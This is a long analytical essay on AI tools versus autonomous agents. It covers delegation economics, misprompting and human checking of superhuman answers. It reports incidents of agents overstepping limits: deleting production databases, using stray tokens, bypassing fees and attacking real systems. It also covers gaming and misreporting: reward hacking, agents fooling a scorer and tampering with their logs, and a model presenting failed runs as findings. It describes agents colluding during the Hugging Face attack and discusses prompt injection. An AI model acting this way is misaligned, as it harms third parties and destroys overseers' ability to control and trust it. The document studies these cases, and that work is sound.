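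A rough calculation shows what the rise means for someone deciding whether to delegate. Suppose a client tries the agent first, spends an hour checking the result, and pays a professional for 11.5 hours whenever the agent has failed. The expected human time is

1 + (1 − s) × 11.5 hours

where s is the agent's success rate. At 2.5% the total is 12.2 hours, so trying the agent wastes time. At 41.3% it is 7.8 hours, a saving of about a third. The agent starts to pay for itself at a success rate of about 9%, which the leading models passed in the middle of 2026. Steady progress could therefore produce a sudden change in how much people delegate. But the client in this example still checks every result, because nothing distinguishes the 99 good projects from the 141 bad ones in advance.

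Models did less well when Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested them on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, October 2026) describes a trial of six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met about 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee, but counts this as failure because someone would have had to reject or fix every piece of work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a tight limit on answer length that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

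Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, which is a problem when a model has to decide whether its own work is finished.

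These results are compatible with the rise in the Remote Labor Index, because a freelance project comes with a complete brief, whereas an employee has to know what colleagues already tried and what the organisation considers a good chart. Epoch had dropped one chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This is a single small case, but Epoch handed over part of the work soon after the model could do it.

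### How large the gap is

Anthropic concluded in February that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them, which it called a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence was that METR estimated Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person about five hours, with a 50% success rate, while the longest Claude Code turns lasted about 42 minutes.

Anthropic warns that the two figures measure different things. If the agent works five times as fast as a person, a 45-minute turn covers three and three-quarter hours of human work, and most of the gap disappears. The 45-second median isn't good evidence of caution either, because a person who asks for a one-line change hasn't withheld any autonomy when the agent finishes it in less than a minute.

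Figures from Anthropic's own staff are more useful. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. So staff could intervene less without getting worse results. But the models also improved over those months, so it is hard to know whether staff could safely have intervened less sooner.

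Autonomy depends mostly on how an agent is deployed, but the agent's own behaviour also limits it. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than its users interrupted it. In about a third of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval. Anthropic trains the model to ask when an instruction is unclear. Training it to ask less would give it more autonomy in practice, even if users changed no settings.

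In some jobs, then, people give AI less autonomy than it can handle, and in others they probably give it more. For example, anyone who had let GPT-6 Astra publish that pilot experiment without reading it would have given it too much autonomy.

### Assistants that start work unasked

Programmers are used to giving software access to their files, but that doesn't show whether other people will accept agents. Two products from late 2026, OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, are relevant to that question.

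A Dot is an assistant that keeps working between conversations and has its own computer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy all begin with a request from the user, but a Dot can also find tasks itself. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, reads the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request "once you approve". A Dot might also spot an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal.

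The agent can look, compare and prepare without being asked, but the person decides when money or a commitment is involved. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users set the goals, define what a Dot may do alone and can add rules, and that a separate check runs before it acts. Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reports that users must approve purchases made through ChatGPT's payment feature.

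Other approvals cover much more than one action. Since 2 December, a Dot has been able to log in to websites with saved passwords. The user approves the login, but Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) notes that the Dot then stays signed in until the session expires. A user who approves a login so the Dot can check one delivery date may have given it access to the whole account.

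How many people have accepted these terms is less clear. Forlini calls Muse popular but gives no user numbers for it or for Dots. Even a count of accounts wouldn't show how many people had accepted the terms, since people can open an account without connecting a bank or an inbox. Dots launched in September on a $100-a-month plan. In December OpenAI extended them to its $20 plan and switched them on by default for large organisations, though people who have access to a Dot don't necessarily use one.

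The delay before the cheaper plan came from the cost of computing and had little to do with caution about autonomy. OpenAI described Dots as "compute-heavy", and Forlini reports that the company widened access after making its models more efficient. An assistant that watches somebody's affairs all day uses far more computation than one that waits for questions, so the price of computing has also been limiting autonomy. That limit is weakening, since the newer GPT-6.2 Sol does harder everyday tasks for about a seventh of what GPT-6 Astra costs.

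### Where people hold autonomy back

In Anthropic's sample of agents built by other companies, software engineering accounted for nearly half of all actions, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. There is less evidence from outside the AI companies, but it is consistent with theirs. Anthropic cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, who found that the agents businesses actually ran tended to be simple and supervised by people.

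Claude also rated groups of similar actions in the sample from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, meaning the harm a mistake could do. The table lists some of the groups with unusually high scores on either scale.

| What the agent was doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
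| Installing fixes in live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Watching email and alerting people to urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |

The pattern in the table may not mean that people are keeping control of dangerous jobs, because groups picked for a high score on one scale would tend to score lower on the other anyway. In the full sample, few groups scored high on both scales. The riskiest group, which involved hiding code for stealing access keys inside ordinary features, had an autonomy score of 8.0, but Anthropic believes many such cases were security tests. Some of the trades may also have been simulations.

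Programmers can test code and usually undo a bad change. Checking a diagnosis or a contract may take as much expertise as writing it, so trust will probably grow more slowly there, as Anthropic expects. The law can also limit autonomy. In a separate study of the labour market, Anthropic gives the example of authorising prescription refills. Researchers had rated this as a task that a language model could speed up, but Anthropic had not seen Claude doing it. Its general explanations for such gaps include legal limits, the need for particular software and required human checks.

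People still use AI where these barriers exist. Lawyers, managers and salespeople were among the fastest-growing groups of Claude Code users outside software. A lawyer might have an agent write a script that flags missing clauses in a folder of contracts, then read the flagged contracts personally. The agent has considerable autonomy in writing the script, but the lawyer still decides what legal advice to give.

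### Whether tools are becoming agents

In software, the prediction that people would turn tools into agents has largely come true. The share of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, that show activity by programming agents more than doubled after late 2025, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. A few years earlier, most of these users could at best have pasted in code from a chatbot. The users or their employers chose the change, as Gwern expected. The usage records contain no evidence that a model resisted staying a tool, but they would be unlikely to show it, since they measure autonomy rather than a model's goals.

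The evidence for other work is much weaker, partly because everyone in the Claude Code studies had already chosen to use an agent. Autonomy could rise steadily among these users while most people kept typing questions into a chat window and reading the answers. To tell whether AI as a whole is moving from tools to agents, researchers would need to measure the share of all use that goes through agents, using the same method at several companies and including unattended runs.

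It would also help to know what agents are permitted to do, not only what they have done. An agent that has permission to delete a database but has never used it looks harmless in a log of its actions. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's scaffold, the code that runs it, without running the agent. Such scores would cost little and could cover many products, but they would miss permissions that a user grants later, such as a Dot's access to a bank account.

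A company could test how much of the change reflects real preference by varying the default. It could start half of its new users in a mode where they approve each action and the other half in an automatic mode, then follow both groups for six months. If 60% of the first group switched to automatic and only 5% of the second switched to approving actions, users would clearly want to hand over the autonomy. If hardly anyone in either group switched, the company's default would determine how much autonomy its users hand over.

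Explaining why owners hand over autonomy is harder, because software fits both explanations. Gwern's is that agents save money, and in software they save a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect careful owners to grant autonomy where mistakes are easy to find and undo, as they are in software. Medicine and law could show which explanation is right. If hospitals and law firms stop requiring human approval while experts still need as long to check an answer as they do now, competition is overriding caution. If they wait until checking gets faster, owners still control the pace.

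## What happens when the instruction is wrong or incomplete

An agent that works for hours without supervision carries out a bad instruction as thoroughly as a good one. Misprompting can therefore cause harm even when the user means well and the system has no goal beyond its current task. The problem could get worse as systems improve, because an instruction leaves most of the method open and a more capable system has more methods available.

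*Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026) describes a harmless example. Willison, a programmer, gave Claude Fable 5 a screenshot of a stray scrollbar, asked it to look for the cause in the outside code that the program relied on, and left the room. A few minutes later the agent was opening browser windows and going to the faulty dialog. Willison hadn't mentioned a browser and had thought the agent couldn't operate one like that, and so had no reason to forbid it.

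A more capable model is also better at inferring what people mean, so more ability doesn't necessarily make misprompting more harmful overall. The harm depends largely on what kind of mistake the user made and whether a person sees the result before it takes effect.

### Asking for the wrong number

People often ask for something they can measure instead of what they want. The manager in the cloud-bill example wants the company to spend less but asks for a 30% cut in the bill. Suppose a second provider offers to do $30,000 worth of the monthly work for $35,000. Moving the work would cut the original bill from $100,000 to $70,000, as requested, but raise the company's total spending to $105,000.

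If the system only gives advice, the engineer reads "move the databases to another provider" and asks what the other provider charges. An unsupervised agent makes the move and reports success, and the company learns of the new charges when the second provider's invoice arrives. But advice protects the company only if the person reading it cares about the real aim. A manager whose bonus depends on lowering the original provider's bill might approve the move.

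Developers make the same mistake when they reward a score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by collecting points. It kept hitting the same targets and never finished the course. In a more recent case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software. The agent obtained the original, submitted a copy and earned a high reward. In its written reasoning, it had considered whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine."

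### Leaving out a limit

The manager also forgot to say that the auditors need the old backups. The engineer caught the omission, but the unsupervised agent did not. In July 2026, a similar omission led an AI model to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then perform them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account. Anthropic instructed the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". One page described a homicide and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the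 page, although the page gave no description of anyone. It left the name and contact fields empty and sent the form.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip had never reached the police, who later found it among the site's spam. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

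Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. A person with the same instructions would almost certainly not have filled in the form, so this was partly a failure of the model's judgement. But one more line in the instructions would probably have prevented it. Allowing the model only to write down its example tasks would also have worked, because the run would then have ended with a sentence suggesting that somebody fill in a form.

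An agent given a list of forbidden actions may do anything the list's author forgot to include. A list of permitted actions is safer because it rules out whatever the author didn't think of, but it makes the agent stop more often. Anthropic could hardly have used a strict list of permitted actions here, because the exercise was meant to have the model invent things to do.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the tip along with a wider set of cases. Claude models had submitted sensitive forms, run commands on other people's servers, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on how they could fetch web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Bot Mutiny describes one case in which a model helping with a statistics project queried a state agency's database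 without paying the required fee.

In most of these cases, the limits seem to have been evident. Anyone can see that a fee is a limit, for example, and the model worked around it. Anthropic calls this "persistence" and says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It has still cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

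### Mistaking the target or the setting

An instruction can be complete and still rest on a false belief about what it applies to. For example, one of the idle test servers on the company's cloud bill might be "test-payments", which an engineer set up as a trial six years ago. It now handles real payments, but only on the last day of each month, and is idle the rest of the time. If the system only recommends switching the server off, somebody may remember what it does, but if an agent switches it off, the company will learn of the mistake from its customers at the end of the month.

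In four of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the testers told Claude that it was working in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines on the open internet. According to the AI Incident Database's *Claude* entry, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched that of the fictional target. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that the prompts also put no limit on where the models could look. Such a limit would have mattered only if the testers' description of the setting was wrong.

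Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search for such cases. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which the model might have had internet access, and found three cases. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

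Four in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, but that rate understates the risk because most of the transcripts came from settings where a model had no way to reach a stranger's computer. Among the 141,000 transcripts from the first scan, the rate was one in 47,000. This second rate is a better guide to what happens when a model attempts an attack exercise and nothing stops it from reaching outside computers, although it covers only a very unusual kind of task.

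Anthropic also tested whether the false belief explained the behaviour by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harming someone but, Anthropic reports, "still took offensive actions". So a correct description of the setting might not have prevented the behaviour. In the original incidents, the models kept to the exercise they had been given, and in some cases they tried to stop.

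### Permissions wider than the task

The damage a mistaken instruction can do depends on the agent's permissions, which are set in the deployment rather than in the instruction. In the cloud-bill example, the careful version of the agent has an account that can only switch off servers. While reading configuration files, it finds an administrator's key that somebody left there. A system that gives advice would mention the key and the engineer would remove it, but an agent determined to reach 30% might use the key to get past its account's limits.

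Something close to this happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. A programming agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) reports that when a credential didn't match, the agent looked for a fix by itself and found an access token in an unrelated file. It then deleted the live database and the backups. The founder, Jer Crane (posting as lifeof_jer), writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took one command and nine seconds.

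The agent's "confession" listed the safety rules it had broken, but a model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of what went wrong. Crane put more blame on the surrounding systems, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway, the hosting company, let a single command wipe a storage volume without confirmation. The backups were on the same volume as the data, and the token worked far outside the staging environment. Changing any one of these would have made the agent's mistake much less damaging.

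OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The loss may have been smaller than it first looked. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) says that Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, but that a full reconstruction would take weeks.

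An earlier deletion, in July 2025, is harder to blame on the instruction. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a programming agent from the company Replit and had declared a freeze, meaning that nothing in the live system was to change. The agent deleted the live database anyway, wiping records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had stated the limit, but only in words, and the agent still had permission to change the database.

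Testers sometimes grant wide permissions on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had switched on internet access, as it normally did at the time, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic called the conditions "deliberately permissive", with no specific restrictions on internet use (quoted in KRDO, 2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

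### Obeying an outsider

In prompt injection, the user's instruction may be good, but the system follows someone else's. An attacker could hide an instruction in the company's usage records for any cost-cutting program to send the account's passwords to an outside address before it changes anything. The engineer would find this absurd if the system only recommended it, but an agent might do it without asking.

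A subtler attacker would plant false information that sounds sensible, such as a note that a certain provider offers the best prices. The system might then recommend that provider, and the engineer would have no reason to object. Having a person carry out the actions protects a company well against strange instructions but much less against false information.

The outsider can also be another AI agent, as OpenAI found when it investigated an attack by its own agents in July 2026.

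### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident of 2026 combined several of these mistakes. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems. In each one, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and get online, and then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

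*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) cites an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages and 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and gained credentials for the company's messaging system. Agents running a second model copied some private test data to a public page. Agents also took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

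OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents.

The agents had trouble with the task itself. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 problems, and ExploitGym had suggested that a few might be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another.

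METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked and how to fool it, whereas early accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The agents could already produce a flag for any problem without solving it properly, but they treated detection by the scorer as a risk. They also tampered with the records of their own actions. None of this raised their scores, because the version of the scorer that OpenAI was using checked only the flag.

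### Misprompting or misalignment

A system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. One way to tell misalignment from misprompting is to ask whether a complete and accurate instruction would have prevented the harm. Such an instruction probably would have prevented the harm in the case of the Philadelphia tip, but not in the case of Lemkin's agent, which already had the relevant instruction.

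The attack on Hugging Face was arguably a case of misprompting. OpenAI told the agents to hack, gave them some problems that may have had no solution, and gave them an enormous amount of computation. It rewarded flags, which were a proxy for skill. OpenAI lists "Difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the prompt, so outsiders can't check whether the agents had clear orders to stay inside the test.

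The agents' written reasoning counts strongly against this explanation. One noted that it was attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope", and that this was "arguably unauthorized", then continued in order to achieve the goal. A better prompt would only have told that agent what it already knew. An omission in a prompt also doesn't explain why agents altered records. OpenAI found that some of this behaviour, including complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents, had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and training had rewarded some of the cheating.

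Another agent paused for the right reason, writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and that its user had asked for something else. A second agent, which had no authority over the first, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI says its agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. This is close to prompt injection, except that the instruction came from a copy of the agent working on a neighbouring problem.

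The attack therefore seems better described as misalignment, triggered by impossible tasks. The agents mostly pursued a passing score, a goal that ends with the task, so calling them misaligned doesn't imply that they had ambitions of their own. But some stopped working on their own problems and gathered access and credentials for the group, and one observed that they had "diverged into swarm". This is some of the clearest evidence so far that agents will pursue instrumental goals nobody assigned, although those goals still served a test that people had set.

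OpenAI could settle more of the question by rerunning the unsolved problems in a properly sealed network. Half the agents would get only the original prompt. The other half would also get an explicit instruction to stay inside the test, and full credit for correctly reporting that they were stuck. If rule-breaking nearly disappeared in the second group, the prompt and the scoring would be more to blame.

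Anthropic thinks behavior like that in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. The PocketOS incident gives some reason to doubt this, because that agent was doing routine maintenance when it picked up a token nobody had given it.

### Counting the incidents

The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, collects reports of AI systems that lie, ignore instructions or escape their users' control. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains that the Observatory looks at real use because laboratory tests for scheming may produce behaviour that never occurs elsewhere. The Observatory counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice June's total, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*.

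The reports are posts by users on X, as the German newsletter AInauten points out. People post when something dramatic happens to them, and they post more when the subject is in the news. The attack on Hugging Face became public in mid-July, so many users who would normally have ignored a disobedient agent may have posted about it. The number of people using agents was also rising. If twice as many people used agents in July as in June and the same share of them complained, the number of reports would double even if the agents' behavior hadn't changed.

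The method also misses incidents that aren't made public. Nobody posted about the Philadelphia tip in July, because nobody knew about it. A company that loses a database through a careless prompt has good reasons to keep quiet. So the true number is probably much higher than 300, and the trend is uncertain.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is stricter, counting only cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Of the 44 cases it lists, 25 involved both deception and overreach, meaning that the agent knowingly went beyond its task. This definition excludes cases in which a system faithfully carries out a foolish request, and neither list measures misprompting specifically.

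Developers can do better because they know how many tasks their models perform. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that monitoring found the model circumventing a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. At a million outputs a day, that could still mean nearly 100 cases a day. In a test where researchers supplied the opening of the model's response, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18–25% of cases, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS deletion. The test was artificial, but it suggests that newer models are more careful in at least this respect.

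### What approval is worth

A rough calculation helps to show when a human check is worth paying for. Let N be the number of tasks a company gives its agents in a year, f the chance that a task ends in a damaging mistake, and r the share of those mistakes that nobody can undo. An irreversible mistake costs C and a reversible one costs u to repair. The expected damage is

N × f × (r × C + (1 − r) × u)

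A company that runs 10,000 tasks a year and makes one damaging mistake per 1,000 tasks would make ten such mistakes a year. If one in ten is irreversible and costs $200,000, and the others cost $2,000 each to repair, the expected annual damage is $200,000 + (9 × $2,000), or $218,000.

If a reviewer approves every task, spending three minutes on each at $100 an hour, the reviews take 500 hours and cost $50,000 a year. All these numbers are invented. The table compares this arrangement with others.

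| Arrangement | Expected damage | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | $218,000 | – | $218,000 |
| A careful reviewer catches 80% of mistakes | $43,600 | $50,000 | $93,600 |
| A bored reviewer catches 20% | $174,400 | $50,000 | $224,400 |
| Longer review of the riskiest 5% of tasks only | $74,000 | $10,000 | $84,000 |
| No approval, but only 1% of mistakes are irreversible | $39,800 | – | $39,800 |

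The fourth row assumes that the riskiest 500 tasks contain 90% of the irreversible mistakes, and that the reviewer spends 12 minutes on each task and catches 80% of the irreversible mistakes in them. It doesn't count any reversible mistakes the reviewer catches.

Requiring approval saves more money than it costs only if the reviewer catches at least 23% of the mistakes. Someone who has clicked "yes" to several thousand harmless requests may catch fewer. The cheapest arrangement has no reviewer and instead uses systems that make most mistakes reversible, for example by holding every deletion for thirty days. The company could spend over $50,000 a year on the extra storage and still do better than with the careful reviewer. These figures seem to support Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for reversible actions, and PocketOS might have lost very little if its deletions had been held in this way.

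The result depends heavily on the worst case being only $200,000. If each mistake also had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a billion dollars of damage to other people, the company's expected damage would rise by just $10,000 a year, and the company might never notice the risk. But if 100,000 companies ran their agents the same way, such a disaster would happen about once a year.

### From a local loss to a catastrophe

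Nobody has yet documented a catastrophe caused by misprompting. The documented cases ended with a deleted database, a break-in or a false report. To do much more damage, an error would have to reach systems that many people depend on, and either spread faster than people could contain it or persist despite their efforts to stop it.

Mistakes with a common cause could make many agents fail at once. If 100,000 agents each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of making a damaging mistake every day, about 100 go wrong daily, and their owners clean up. If they all run the same model, and it misreads a common instruction on one day in 1,000, the average is still 100 a day, but all 100,000 go wrong on the same day. There is some evidence that failures cluster. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, and 700 of OpenAI's agents joined one attack after reading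 each other's messages.

Slow discovery is the best-documented problem. Crane knew about the lost database almost at once because it was Crane's own. When strangers were harmed, the people responsible took much longer to notice. OpenAI took more than a week to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip. The fourth of Anthropic's incidents happened in January and came to light in August. A mistake that grew during such a delay could become very large before anyone began to correct it.

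An error would be even worse if the agents resisted correction. The agents at OpenAI altered their records to fool a scorer, not to hide from people, but the changes could also mislead anyone who relied on the records. OpenAI was still able to stop the test runs and lock away the model, and did so. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check that blocks an attempt to escape a test before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such checks deal with the agents' speed, but only if they recognise the attempt.

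The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the summer's incidents at Level 2 on its scale of loss of control. The rating describes how serious these events were but doesn't measure the chance of something worse. The evidence that a catastrophe could happen is therefore indirect. Agents have shown several of the behaviours it would require, but separately, and in settings where the stakes were low or the targets could recover.

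Better models may make fewer mistakes per task without reducing the danger. If the rate falls tenfold while people give agents a hundred times as many tasks, there will be ten times as many mistakes, and by then owners will probably have trusted the agents with more valuable things.

A tool that only gives advice can't do harm until a person acts on what it says, but it can give many people the same bad advice. If a million farmers ask the same system how to get rid of a pest and none of them mentions bees, it may recommend the same treatment to all of them, and the harm to bees might take a season to appear. Any farmer could refuse the advice, but only those who already knew about the danger to bees would have a reason to.

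## Whether people can check answers they could not have produced

Karnofsky's case for tools relied on people inspecting a plan before anyone acts on it, but inspection only protects those who can tell a good plan from a bad one. Users of a superhuman tool usually could not have worked out the answer alone. Whether they can still check it depends heavily on the kind of answer.

### Answers that are easy to check

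Some answers take enormous work to find and hardly any to check. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler conjectured that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers could never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 the mathematicians Lander and Parkin found a counterexample by computer search:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides of the equation 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵ equal 61,917,364,224. Anyone with a calculator can confirm this without understanding the search that found it, and the equation would be just as convincing if it came from an AI system with a hidden goal.

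Lean does something similar for general arguments, since nobody has to follow a proof that it has checked. But the reader still has to check that the theorem is the one they wanted, because Lean only confirms that the proof establishes the theorem as written.

Mistakes in the wording of a theorem are easy to miss. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0, and a statement that looks like ordinary arithmetic may mean something else. A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no such primes. An engineer might ask for a proof that a control program never overheats a reactor, and list conditions that can't all hold at once. The proof would pass the checker, but it wouldn't apply to any real reactor.

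Formal proofs still save a lot of work, because people need to read only the statement, which may be half a page long when the proof is two hundred. But even in mathematics, most of the results in OpenAI's October release came without complete Lean versions, so someone has to read their proofs.

People can partly check computer programs they could not have written, since they can run them and see what happens. Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions that produced code and counted those that ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests. People in software jobs met this standard in 34% of sessions and people in other jobs in 29%, although many of the second group probably could not have written the code. Knowing the subject mattered more than occupation. Across all sessions, novices at the task met the standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate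 knowledge. But tests only cover what somebody thought to test, so a program that leaks customers' data may still appear to work.

### Diagnoses, policies and long plans

Some diagnoses are as easy to check as Euler's counterexample. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a simulated case from a study of Microsoft's diagnostic system. The patient had had months of falls, weak legs, bruising and bleeding gums, and had lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation with several causes. Microsoft's system linked the symptoms to the patient's stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit, and proposed scurvy. The vitamin C test it ordered confirmed the diagnosis, and a doctor who would never have thought of scurvy could read the result.

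Many other diagnoses have no decisive test. The doctor may have to start a treatment and see whether it works, and patients often get better or worse for unrelated reasons.

Policies are harder to check. If a system advises a government to change how it taxes land, the effects may take ten years to appear, and nobody can compare the country with a copy of itself that kept the old tax. Someone reviewing a long plan before it starts also has to judge steps that nobody has fully worked out.

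People often want superhuman advice most in these areas, where checking it is hardest.

### When the expert's answer is the wrong one

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, but the team doubts that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. They asked for numerical answers wherever possible so that they could grade by comparing numbers. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of less than $3 each.

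Astra's score looked lower at first because Chandra and colleagues took several more of its answers for errors when they differed from the experts' solutions. They went back to the experts, whose solutions turned out to contain subtle mistakes. After the experts corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases.

If those experts had been reviewers with a veto, they would have rejected correct answers. Encouragingly, they recognised the right answer once a disagreement made them look again. But they noticed the disagreement only because they had already solved the problems themselves, which people reviewing a superhuman system often won't be able to do.

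Some of the models' real mistakes were easier to see than others. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, two of the weaker models, used formulas for five-dimensional spacetime in a problem about four dimensions, which an expert might spot at a glance. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made subtler errors. For example, it once took the starting data from a relevant paper instead of from the question. The comparison is small, but it suggests that as a system improves, its remaining mistakes will be the ones reviewers find hardest to catch.

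Without web access, Astra also wrongly rejected two problems as impossible. This kind of answer is especially hard to check because it gives the user no number to test, and most people who had failed to solve the problem would tend to believe it.

### A doctor's veto over a better diagnostician

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the study that included the scurvy case. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, explains how the test works. The system receives a short case summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A "gatekeeper" program supplies results from the case record, or a realistic invented result if the record has none. A "judge" program then scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the recorded one, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

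| Cases | Microsoft's system | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* points out that the physicians worked individually, whereas a hospital might give such cases to a team of specialists. The simulation also didn't measure whether patients would have recovered.

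Suppose a physician reviews the system's diagnoses of the complex cases, 17% of which are wrong. If the physician's 36% success rate held for those wrong diagnoses too, the physician would correctly diagnose 36% of them, or about 6% of all cases. A physician who could always tell when to overrule the system would therefore raise accuracy from 83% to 89%, while one who overruled it at every disagreement would lower accuracy to 36%. The possible loss is much larger than the possible gain, which is probably less than 6 points in practice because the cases the system gets wrong are likely to be hard for physicians too.

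This calculation leaves out some of what a physician does. In the simulation, everything relevant was in a written record, but a physician in a hospital can see that the patient is confused or has stopped taking a drug. A physician can also use a veto to ask for one more test first, without claiming to know better. For both reasons, the scores understate the value of the physician's review, by an amount that can't be determined from this study.

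### Accepting wrong advice

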